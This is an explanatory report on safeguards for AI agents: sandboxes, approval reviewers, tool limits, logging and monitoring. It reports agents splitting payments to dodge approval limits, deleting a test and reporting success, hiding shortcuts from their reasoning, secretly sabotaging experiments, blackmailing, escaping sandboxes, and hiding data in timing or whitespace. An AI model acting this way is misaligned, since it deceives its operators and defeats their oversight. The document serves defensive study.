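Anthropic found that its automated reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to read and let the agent's framing influence the decision. The reviewer was a model, but a busy manager could easily be influenced in the same way.

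The invoice agent's approval screen could show the invoice total, the amount already paid and the account on file, all taken from the company's own systems. By the second request, the manager would see that $9,000 of a $27,000 invoice had already been paid, whatever the agent had written.

Better evidence helps only if the request reaches a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their automated review does not protect against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request or cause harm without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation also says that the reviewer evaluates an action only when the agent requests permission to cross a boundary. The invoice agent never needed to request approval under the original $10,000 limit.

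*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer route and not to work around the block, but the agent may ignore that instruction. Software therefore stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user how to proceed. The invoice company could be stricter and freeze an invoice after one refusal until a person releases it, so that the agent couldn't try again with smaller payments.

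## Sandboxing and tool limits in coding agents

A sandbox still applies if the agent tries a different command, unlike the refusal of a single action. Sandboxes matter most for coding agents, which write and run code. The invoice company might use a coding agent to maintain its payment software.

### What a sandbox restricts

A coding agent on a developer's computer has the developer's own permissions unless something restricts it. By default, OpenAI lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the project folder, with no internet access. Sandboxes in general restrict four things:

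| | Typical restriction | What a coding task may need | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Write only in the project folder | Edit code and tests | Damage anything in that folder |
| Network | Connect only to listed addresses | Download packages, contact the model | Send data to a listed address |
| Processes | Apply the same limits to every program the agent starts | Run tests and build tools | Run harmful code within those limits |
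| Credentials | Keep keys outside and attach them to approved requests | Log in to a code repository | Misuse whatever the key allows there |

File and network restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing works only if it covers every relevant effect of the agent's actions.

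Sandboxes also differ in strength. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes those that share the computer's kernel (the core of its operating system), those that rely on a programming language's runtime, and those that run each job in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. A virtual machine generally protects the computer better than a container that shares its kernel, but it doesn't protect the files that the user puts inside it. Prasakis's own sandbox, also called SideKernel, automatically shares the current folder for convenience, and Prasakis accepts that the agent could read, edit or destroy anything there.

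Limits on file access and outgoing connections can work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only such limits could have stopped this, because the instructions came from the legitimate user.

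### Why real access weakens a sandbox

A coding agent needs a network connection, credentials and a way to hand back its work. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, points out that each can also be used to do harm. Ghosh's system gives every job a virtual machine with no network card, so all connections go through a checkpoint outside the machine. The agent sees only a placeholder for each key, and the checkpoint inserts the real key in requests to approved addresses. The agent's changes come back as a list of edits, which the system accepts or rejects file by file.

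This narrows the agent's access a lot, but Ghosh acknowledges that the system doesn't check what the agent sends to an approved address. It also doesn't record everything that happens inside the virtual machine.

Suppose the invoice company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in its payment software. The test checks that payments above $10,000 require approval. The agent deletes the test and reports that all tests now pass. The sandbox allows the deletion because the agent needs to edit files in the project folder to do its job. A file-by-file check could hold the deletion for review, but the reviewer would have to recognize why that test mattered.

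Sandboxing becomes harder as an agent's task grows. An agent that only drafts code can work without access to the live payment system, but one that also installs the code needs that access, which opens the sandbox where a mistake would do the most damage. Anthropic now treats approving a network address as granting a capability, because the agent may be able to use every function available there. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

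Isolation also makes monitoring harder. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork contained the agent but kept out customers' security software. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Many developers don't use a sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey, 26 of 68 coding-agent users (38.2%) currently ran one, and 35 never had. Of those who didn't use one, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking, setup and sharing files. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university networks, and a third of them worked in security, so use among ordinary developers may well be lower.

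### From the OWASP Top 10 to a coding agent

In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tried to turn the OWASP Top 10 into controls that a company could give to all its developers. A harness is the software around the model, which NIST calls scaffolding. Gore assumed that the developer has no security expertise, works on one computer, and lets the agent act without asking permission. The main threat was malicious material from outside, such as a web page or an add-on.

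Gore assigned four kinds of control to the first five OWASP entries. Sandboxing addresses tool misuse, privilege abuse and unexpected code execution. Tool selection, which blocks particular commands, addresses tool misuse and supply chain problems. Scanning add-ons before installation and content protection, which filters text before it reaches the model, both address goal hijack and supply chain problems.

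Gore then ran 23 simple tests on Claude Code and Codex, with and without the controls. A pass scored one point and a mixed result half a point. Gore also built SHarD, a version of the open-source coding agent Pi that installs with a single command and includes every control except content protection. The table gives scores before and after Gore added the controls:

| Type of test | Number of tests | Claude Code | Codex | Pi, then SHarD |
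|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content protection | 9 | 66.7%, then 66.7% | 61.1%, then 61.1% | 37.5%, then 44.4% (no filter) |
| Add-on scanning | 6 | 58.3%, then 100% | 16.7%, then 75.0% | 58.3%, then 100% |
| Tool selection | 2 | 50.0%, then 100% | 50.0%, then 50.0% | 50.0%, then 100% |
| Sandboxing | 6 | 58.3%, then 100% | 50.0%, then 83.3% | 66.7%, then 100% |

The content protection filter reacted in only one of its nine tests. It also misclassified the add-on scanner as a prompt injection, which broke scanning, so Gore had to switch the filter off outside those nine tests.

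Leaving it out was reasonable for a package that has to work without expert help. But the omission leaves goal hijack with only one assigned control, add-on scanning, which does nothing about instructions in an ordinary document. The sandbox might limit the damage afterwards. Nominal coverage is unchanged because every entry that had a control still has one.

Gore gives SHarD an adjusted score of 100%, but this falls to 78.3% when the nine excluded content tests are counted. The 100% comes from just 14 tests, three of which only check that permitted actions still work. The perfect score for tool selection is based on one successful file creation and one blocked deletion. SHarD blocks two deletion commands, and Gore acknowledges that a determined agent could get around this.

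The scanner worked well in the tests, although tasks took about two to eight minutes with it and at most 30 seconds without it. It seems to rely on the agent following an instruction to scan before installing. Two tests included text telling the agent to skip the scan, and SHarD passed both, but an instruction still offers less assurance than a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

As intended, Gore's tests show whether each control works at all, not how well it resists a range of attacks. They also exposed a practical problem that a catalogue wouldn't reveal. The sandbox's network filter clashed with Codex's own, and Gore couldn't get the two to work together.

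### The risks left out of scope

Gore assigned no controls to the other five OWASP entries. Leaving out messages between agents makes sense for an agent that works alone, but leaving out memory poisoning is more doubtful. Gore argues that memory poisoning requires a long-term store such as a database. However, Anthropic warns that instruction files and shared folders can also carry planted text from one session to the next.

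Gore considers human-agent trust exploitation relevant but leaves it out of the experiment, saying that one researcher can't reliably simulate being deceived by an agent. This is a fair reason, since someone who has planned the deception will be looking for it. Researchers with more participants can test it, as the studies of approval prompts did. The risk remains for Gore's assumed user, who has no security training and is likely to believe a report that all the tests passed.

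The reason for excluding rogue agents is weaker. Gore says the risk requires an agent to operate undetected and persistently across an environment, which doesn't apply to a coding agent on one computer. But OWASP's main example, the Replit incident, involved a single coding agent.

One of Gore's tests also produced behaviour close to this category. Gore asked the unmodified Pi agent to connect to a malicious tool server, which Pi doesn't support. Instead of reporting this, the agent searched the computer, found Claude Code and added the server to that program's settings. It may only have been trying to help, and there is no sign that it hid anything, but changing another agent on the same computer went well beyond the request.

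Gore notes that a sandbox could have prevented this by restricting the folders the agent could reach. Sandboxing therefore offers some protection against rogue agents, even though Gore's table lists no control for them. A sandbox would not have protected the deleted test, because the test was in a folder the agent needed.

Anthropic lists harmful actions nobody asked for as one of three main risks from its agents. It warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down." A company that copied Gore's scope would have no test for this risk.

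### What AgentWarden blocked and what the model refused

Another approach is to give an agent fewer tools. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that has at least 15 tools available in every session, even though summarising a document may need only one.

AgentWarden first sorts a request into one of six types, such as summarising or writing code. It tells the agent about only the tools for that type and disables the rest. For a summary, this cut the number of tools from 15 to four. A separate checker examines each tool call before it runs, using fixed rules and, for some calls, a small AI model. A third component learns from past sessions which tools each type of task needs.

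The learning component is the least proven part of AgentWarden. In 20 live sessions, the agent used about 56% of the tools it was offered, compared with 5% in a larger batch of simulated sessions without limits. But in production testing, the learned policy offered only a memory-search tool for every type of task, so AgentWarden had to fall back on handwritten rules.

The main evaluation used 500 automatically generated tasks, 400 ordinary and 100 adversarial, with DeepSeek-chat as the agent's model. The adversarial tasks included prompts to ignore instructions or hand over credentials. The checker blocked 26.2% of the 447 tool calls, including all 70 attempts to run commands and all eight attempts to start another agent. The rules ban both tools outright, which makes these two results less impressive. The checker also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

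The 100 adversarial tasks ended as follows:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The checker blocked a tool call | 38 |
| The model refused | 54 |
| The model made no dangerous tool call, and the task passed | 8 |

Sidik and Rokach add the first two rows to get 92% coverage for the model and the infrastructure together. That is fair for the combination, but a catalogue that credited a sandbox with all 92 would overstate its effect. The checker stands between the model and its tools and is not itself a sandbox. The model would presumably have refused the same 54 tasks without the checker, so the checker prevented harm in at most 38.

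The 38% figure also doesn't measure how reliable the checker is, because the checker had nothing to block when the model refused a task. Sidik and Rokach report that no dangerous tool call got past it. A better test would send the same dangerous calls directly to the checker, whether or not a particular model would have made them.

The split between what the checker blocks and what the model refuses also changes with the model. In smaller tests, the checker blocked about 75% of adversarial tasks for a small Qwen model, which refused almost none. With Google's Gemma 4, the checker blocked four of eight tasks and the model refused the other four. A company that credited its sandbox with DeepSeek's refusals could switch to a cheaper model and lose much of its protection without realising it.

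The distinction matters even more when an agent misbehaves on its own. A refusal depends on the model's judgement, which has already failed if the agent decides to split a payment or delete a test. The company then has to rely on its external controls, which help only if they detect that the action is harmful.

AgentWarden often failed to stop attacks that used the agent's permitted tools. Sidik and Rokach tested it with 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. In the banking tasks, the rate was 92.4% either way. AgentWarden controls which tools an agent calls, not what it reads, so an agent that is supposed to make payments can still send one to an attacker without any extra tool.

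### What four vendors supply

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer companies that build on their AI platforms. The survey relied mainly on vendors' documentation from May 2026. It found some commercial version of 15 of the 20 safeguards it considered, but customers still have to do much of the work:

| Safeguard | What the vendors supply | What customers still have to do |
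|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | All four let customers define which tools an agent can call and the format of each call | Decide which actions are acceptable, such as how much the agent may pay per invoice |
| Sandboxing | OpenAI offers its own sandbox for agents; Ansari classes the other three vendors' offerings mainly as guidance, although Google also has a code execution service | Build or configure the sandbox, and choose the files and addresses it allows |
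| Off-switches | Vendors can limit or suspend accounts and retire models | Stop a particular agent in the middle of a task |

Vendors' finished products can include safeguards that their developer platforms do not. Anthropic includes a sandbox in Claude Code, but a company that builds its own agent with Anthropic's command-line tool must supply the environment where commands run. OpenAI's customers still have some decisions to make. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises them to isolate workloads, use separate environments for users who must not share data, and allow only approved outgoing connections.

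Ansari also rated the safeguards against four kinds of adversary: the model's developer, the company deploying it, its users, and anyone who retrains it. Each could have low, medium or high capability, which gives 12 combinations. The pairing of sandboxing and tool authorisation was rated adequate in two, partly effective in five, inadequate in two and not applicable in three. Ansari based these judgements on documents and earlier research, not on attacks against the products.

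None of the four adversaries is the agent itself. The invoice company can use the survey to find a sandbox, but not to judge whether it would contain an agent that tries to get around a limit. The vendor's off-switch works mostly at the level of accounts and models. To stop the third $9,000 payment, the company would need its own way to cancel the agent's bank access, and someone or something to notice the first two payments.

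## Logs of agents' actions and reasoning

Keeping a log is the usual way to notice the first two payments. But an agent can leave several records of the same work, which differ in what they contain and who could falsify them.

### Three records of the same Friday

An agent's actions can be recorded in its own report and in the log of tool calls kept by its framework (the software around the model). The operating system can also record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. Programs have to do these things through requests to the kernel, known as system calls, so a trace of those calls doesn't depend on what the agent or its tools report.

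| Record | What it would show of the split payment | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | "All invoices paid", and that the work was routine | The agent, or an attacker whose planted text it follows |
| The framework's log | Three payment requests for $9,000 and three receipts | Anyone who can edit the log file, including the agent if the file is in a folder it can write to; a tampered tool could also return a false receipt |
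| The operating system's trace | The payment tool contacting the bank three times | An administrator of the machine, or a program that manages to interfere with the tracing |

The records are most useful when someone compares them. Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed. If the operating system has no record of a test program starting, the report is false.

The framework's log can be incomplete even when the agent is honest. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third-party tool that secretly reads the user's credentials during routine work and sends them to an attacker. The framework records an ordinary request and result, while only the operating system's trace shows the extra file access and connection.

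### Tamper-evident logging

Dehghantanha asks whether reviewers can trust an agent's logs after an attack, since the attacker may have tried to hide the evidence. Tamper-evident logging makes changes to a log detectable but doesn't prevent them.

The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different one. The logging software calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

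fingerprint 3 = hash(fingerprint 2, entry 3)

If someone later changes the second payment from $9,000 to $900, the second fingerprint no longer matches its entry. If they recalculate that fingerprint, the third no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A chain alone can't expose all tampering. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can change entries and recalculate every fingerprint, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks correct. So the company needs to send each entry, or at least the latest fingerprint, to the separate log machine described earlier, which should accept new entries but no edits or deletions.

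A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it, and Dehghantanha notes that an insider could disable logging altogether. If the software adds a "still running" entry every minute, a gap in the log at least becomes visible.

The operating system's trace needs the same protection. King and colleagues ran their tracing program in the same container as the agent and stored the trace there. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with the tracing. The trace would record the attempt, but their detectors don't look for it. Their results therefore apply only when nobody has tampered with the trace.

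### Detection with and without operating-system evidence

King and colleagues, from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running on a small Claude model. Each session ran in its own container, and its trace captured about 3,500 events on average. They also kept an application record of the user's request, the list of available tools, and the agent's messages and tool calls.

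Some sessions were ordinary work. In others, King and colleagues tampered with a tool, planted instructions in something the agent would read, or had the user disguise a harmful request as a harmless task. They counted 1,358 sessions as successful attacks. The main comparison group was 1,225 ordinary sessions and 1,002 in which the agent never used the malicious material.

Ten detectors then gave each session a suspicion score, using the application record, the trace or both. King and colleagues report AUROC, which measures how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

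The harder test used types of attack that were absent from the detectors' training data. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.703 with the application record, 0.750 with the trace and 0.850 with both. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both records. The highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model given only the trace. Falco, a common rule-based monitor for Linux servers, scored 0.572 with its default rules, so collecting a trace doesn't help much without a detector suited to agents.

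The benefit depends heavily on the attack. These are average scores across the ten detectors, in an easier test where training included the same kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Application record | Trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
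| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first row, the agent's transcript shows neither the reading nor the copying, so the application record is nearly useless. In the fourth row, the whole effect is in the text, and the trace adds little. The audit-log result is based on only 11 attacks, so it is much less certain than the first row's result, which is based on 244.

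The figures somewhat favour the detectors, because a session counted as an attack only if at least one of the records showed the intended effect. King and colleagues excluded 396 sessions in which the agent used the malicious material but neither record showed that effect. When they counted these sessions as attacks in the harder test, no detector they rechecked lost more than 0.045, so the exclusion made little difference.

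Changing the agent can matter more. King and colleagues tested four detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, built on a Mistral model. Three still scored above 0.75, but one fell to 0.662. That detector relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often doesn't. A company that switches agents would need to retest its monitor.

### The study's own coverage count

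King and colleagues compared their attacks with 25 OWASP categories, made up of the ten risks for language models and the original 15 threats for agents. They classed 11 as represented and three as partly covered, and their headline figure of 14 combines the two.

A category counts as represented if the collection includes at least one attack of that kind, regardless of how many variants OWASP describes or how well the detectors did. The count is therefore closer to a list of the kinds of attack King and colleagues tried than to a measure of tested coverage, although the detection scores provide some of the missing evidence.

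T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviours) is one of the three partly covered categories. The study covers only cases in which the agent writes something outside its task. In all the attacks, someone had supplied a malicious tool, text or request, so the results don't show whether a trace would expose an agent that misleads its operator on its own initiative. The study excludes human manipulation (T15) because it affects a person rather than the computer.

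### Failures that leave no distinctive trace

King and colleagues name three kinds of attack that neither record can reveal. A tool can return false content, and an attacker can send information through the timing of tool calls or hide it in the spaces of ordinary-looking text. At the invoice company, a tampered lookup tool might return an attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. Both records would look normal, so to detect the fraud someone would have to compare the number with an independent copy of the supplier database.

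The misread amount and the split payment are also hard to see in a trace. Paying $9,400 by mistake involves the same programs, files and connections as paying the correct $94, and a split payment looks like payments to three different suppliers. The trace wouldn't normally show the amounts, because the connection to the bank is encrypted. The framework's log is simpler but does contain the amounts, so it is the better record here.

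This kind of detector may miss quiet misconduct in general. In the study, the median attack and the median ordinary session each started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses. The two groups differed mostly at the extremes, where the busiest 1% of ordinary sessions started at least 63 programs and the busiest 1% of attacks started at least 23,453. An agent that makes two extra payments is far less active than those attacks.

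### What a log can show about intent

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not explain why it took them. If a log shows three payments of $9,000, the agent may have been avoiding an approval limit, the supplier may have agreed to instalments, or a software fault may have divided the payment. A company would respond differently in each case.

The main reason to record a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or use a tool, is that it might state the purpose that the actions leave open. This was the idea behind Singapore's scratchpad control. The reasoning also comes before the action, so a monitor may be able to stop a bad plan. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical for one AI model to monitor another by reading both its actions and its reasoning.

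But, as with the scratchpad, the model may leave out its real reason or reach a decision without writing anything relevant. Training can also make the text less informative, even when nobody intends it to.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts are ways to score well without doing the task properly. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

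This model mostly seems to have done the second. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a LessWrong forum thread, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

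Someone who looked for shortcuts only in the reasoning would have missed about 11% of them at the start of training and 36% at the end, even if they noticed every mention. They would also have seen the word count fall and might have concluded that the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show how often commercial agents hide their reasons. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning is well worth reading.

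Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The invoice company could create similar pressure without noticing if it fine-tuned its agent only on sessions where a monitor found nothing suspicious in the reasoning. That would reward the agent for behaving well, but also for leaving bad behaviour out of its reasoning.

Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at this, but the benchmark that measures it didn't exist when Google released the model. A company can't assume that a new model's reasoning logs will be as informative as the old one's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor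 are weakening.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than an innocent explanation. For example, someone would need to find the supplier's email before believing a claim that the supplier had agreed to instalments.

### When a log becomes a control

A log can prevent harm only if a person or an automated system reads it, although an unread log may still help a later investigation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering either an automatic safeguard or a human review. The person or system reading the log must therefore recognise the problem in time and have the power to act.

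Suppose the agent sends its three payments at 2:00, 2:01 and 2:02 on Friday afternoon:

| Who or what reads the log | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| An auditor, six months later | Change the rules for next time |
| A clerk, at five o'clock | Cancel the payments if the company holds them for a day; otherwise ask the supplier or the bank for help |
| Software that adds up payments after each one | Stop the third payment, and perhaps the second |
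| Software that checks each request against the full invoice before paying | Stop all three |

The detectors in King and colleagues' study score a session only after it ends. They can still help defenders find stolen credentials and replace them before the attacker uses them, but they are too late to stop a bank transfer that goes through immediately.

AISI faced this problem in one of its own cybersecurity tests. In August 2026, it reported that agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming them, tightened internet access, reconsidered the tests' design and began monitoring them as they ran.

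Reading everything in real time can produce too many false alarms. If the company runs 200 sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 5% of them, staff receive ten false alarms a day. They may soon dismiss alarms as automatically as people click through approval prompts. An AUROC score doesn't show how many false alarms staff will get, because that depends on where the company sets the threshold. The US guidance of October 2026 advises organisations to validate their monitors. A sensible trial for this company would include a split payment among many ordinary ones.

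The alarm also has to reach someone other than the absent manager, or nobody will read it until Monday.

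## The Berkeley profile and experiments on deceptive or goal-directed agents

Most catalogues have an entry or two on deceptive agents, such as OWASP's T7 and ASI10. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity covers them at much greater length in its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, released in February 2026. According to PPC Land's trade-press article *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile's most extensive guidance on controls is for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop an agent.

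### How the profile builds on NIST's framework

The profile extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by adding advice on agents to each of its four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. These functions divide up the work of managing AI risks. Unlike SP 800-53, the framework isn't a list of security controls.

Under "govern", a company decides who is responsible for the agent and rates its autonomy from L0, where a person controls it directly, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. The invoice agent is hard to rate because the manager only observes payments under $10,000 but must approve larger ones. A cautious company would apply the stricter requirements to all payments.

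Under "map", the company identifies its risks, which the profile sorts into seven categories. The loss-of-control category includes agents that act faster than people can monitor them, undermine shutdown, or acquire resources and spread on their own. The profile also warns that agents may set their own sub-goals or engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage. It warns that an agent may deceive people by misrepresenting its abilities or intentions to pass an evaluation. In one example, an agent helps draft its own safety rules and subtly promotes one with a loophole.

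The controls for these risks come mostly under "manage". They would affect the split payment in different ways:

| What the profile recommends | What it would do about three payments of $9,000 |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent as untrusted if its reasoning isn't transparent enough, with strict sandboxing, monitoring and containment | Limit the loss, if containment includes a cap on total payments |
| Check the agent's plan before it acts | Stop them, if the plan mentions the split and the checker knows the purpose of the limit |
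| Monitor routine actions automatically, send anomalies and high-stakes decisions to a person, and send the most critical issues to a senior committee | Nothing, if each payment counts as routine |
| Shut the agent down automatically if it goes outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold | Nothing, unless the company has set a threshold for combined payments |
| Withdraw particular capabilities when certain triggers occur | Stop the third payment, if two payments on one invoice are a trigger |
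| Log the agent's reasoning and actions | Record them for anyone who looks |

The Berkeley profile's most useful recommendation for the invoice company, listed under "measure", is to test agents under difficult conditions, including deadlines and limited resources. A tester who followed this advice might recreate the conditions the invoice agent faced on Friday and discover the split before any real money moved. But the profile acknowledges that methods for measuring deception are underdeveloped and that models can sometimes recognise a test.

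*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites the profile as part of a shift towards judging how an agent produced an outcome as well as the outcome. That shift matters for the split payment, where only the agent's method was wrong.

### The Stanford critique and a reply

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address."

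The main objection is that the profile's permission controls (autonomy levels, roles and least privilege) require someone to decide an agent's scope in advance, although the profile acknowledges that this scope can expand and contract with the agent's objectives. Once deployed, an agent may choose tools, request access and delegate work in ways that nobody specified. The essay proposes checking every action as it happens instead, using a filter of allowed actions and a dry run that blocks anything outside the approved list.

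The best reply is that a permission only has to exclude what the company never wants, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. If the invoice agent has no access to payroll, it can't pay a salary however much its plans change. The profile also recommends checking plans before execution and withdrawing capabilities when something goes wrong, so it doesn't rely on fixed permissions alone. The essay's alternative still depends on a list of approved actions, which someone has to write beforehand.

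The essay also argues that human checkpoints come too late, because an agent may make its important decisions before it reaches a threshold such as a set number of tool calls. This is a fair criticism of that kind of threshold but not of all checkpoints, because the software that runs an agent's tool calls can pause before any of them. A third objection is that shutting down one agent doesn't stop others to which it has passed work or access keys. This is harder to answer, because a company would have to track those agents and cancel their access too.

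The critique doesn't quite fit the invoice agent, whose scope never changed. A $9,000 payment to a known supplier was on the approved list from the start, so a filter that checked each action in real time would have allowed all three payments. A cap on total spending, which the essay also recommends, would have worked better. The essay promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls but gives no test results for them.

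### Blackmail in 2025 and what newer models do

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 is the best-known experiment on agents that harm their operators without being prompted by an attacker. It put 16 models in fictional companies where they could read internal emails and send messages. In one scenario, the agent learned that it was about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. In another, the agent had access to confidential defence blueprints that competitors wanted.

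Telling the agent not to engage in blackmail or corporate espionage reduced both behaviours but did not eliminate them. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that explicit prohibitions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its corporate espionage rate from 96% to 75%.

These figures don't show how often an office agent would blackmail someone, because the scenarios offered an unusually strong temptation. The scenarios also resembled fiction. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), suggests that the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 0% on the same group of tests.

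Other kinds of misconduct have persisted. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 14 models from six developers. They used an AI auditor to simulate workplaces, read the most striking transcripts themselves, and then ran each scenario 20 times per model to estimate how often the behaviour recurred.

In one scenario, the agent works at an AI lab and objects to an experiment that the project lead has approved. In the clearest transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had completed successfully. In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to help him hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself.

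| What the agent did | Number of runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Secretly changed the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Kimi K2.6 1, ten other models 0 |
| Changed or blocked the experiment without permission, but told the team | Claude Opus 4.6 13, Claude Sonnet 4.6 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8, GPT-5.5 7 |
| Altered company records to hide evidence for the founder | DeepSeek V4 20, Grok 4.3 19, GPT-5.5 13, Claude Opus 4.8 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0 |

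The first row is closest to the invoice agent, which also broke a rule and then gave a misleading report. Most models that overrode the team did so openly, which is still a failure, but one the team can correct. In the third row, the agent obeys its user, but a company should still worry because an employee could use the same obedience to deceive the company.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios using particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find a scenario in which that model fails. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't clearly explain the behaviour. The results do show that an agent can hide a change from its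 operator when no attacker is involved, and that at least one model did so in more than one run.

### How much explicit instructions help

In November 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic test of instructions. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside, such as a file or a password. The tasks neither required the agent to leave the sandbox nor gave it permission to.

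Anthropic's Siren tests covered more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of weak sandbox, and the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's products. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of cases and misused what was there, which is more serious, in 0.6–1.6%. Misuse was far more common in earlier models. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

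The researchers then changed the agent's instructions to describe the sandbox, state what the agent was allowed to access, and tell it to stop and report if it lacked permission. According to 杨, this reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

That is a much bigger improvement than the prohibitions produced in 2025. The models were newer, the agent had a routine task and faced no threat of replacement, and the instructions gave it something acceptable to do when it got stuck. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

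O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested automated review of actions and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three measures together, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic, which tested only its own models, cautions that these rates come from artificial tests and don't measure risk in ordinary use. It also cautions that the measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox.

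The invoice company could easily apply the lesson by telling the agent, "Any invoice above $10,000 needs approval, even if you pay it in parts. If the manager is away, stop and contact the deputy." This removes the ambiguity in the original rule and gives the agent a way to deal with the deadline. But the agent could still ignore the instruction, so the payment software should enforce the same limit.

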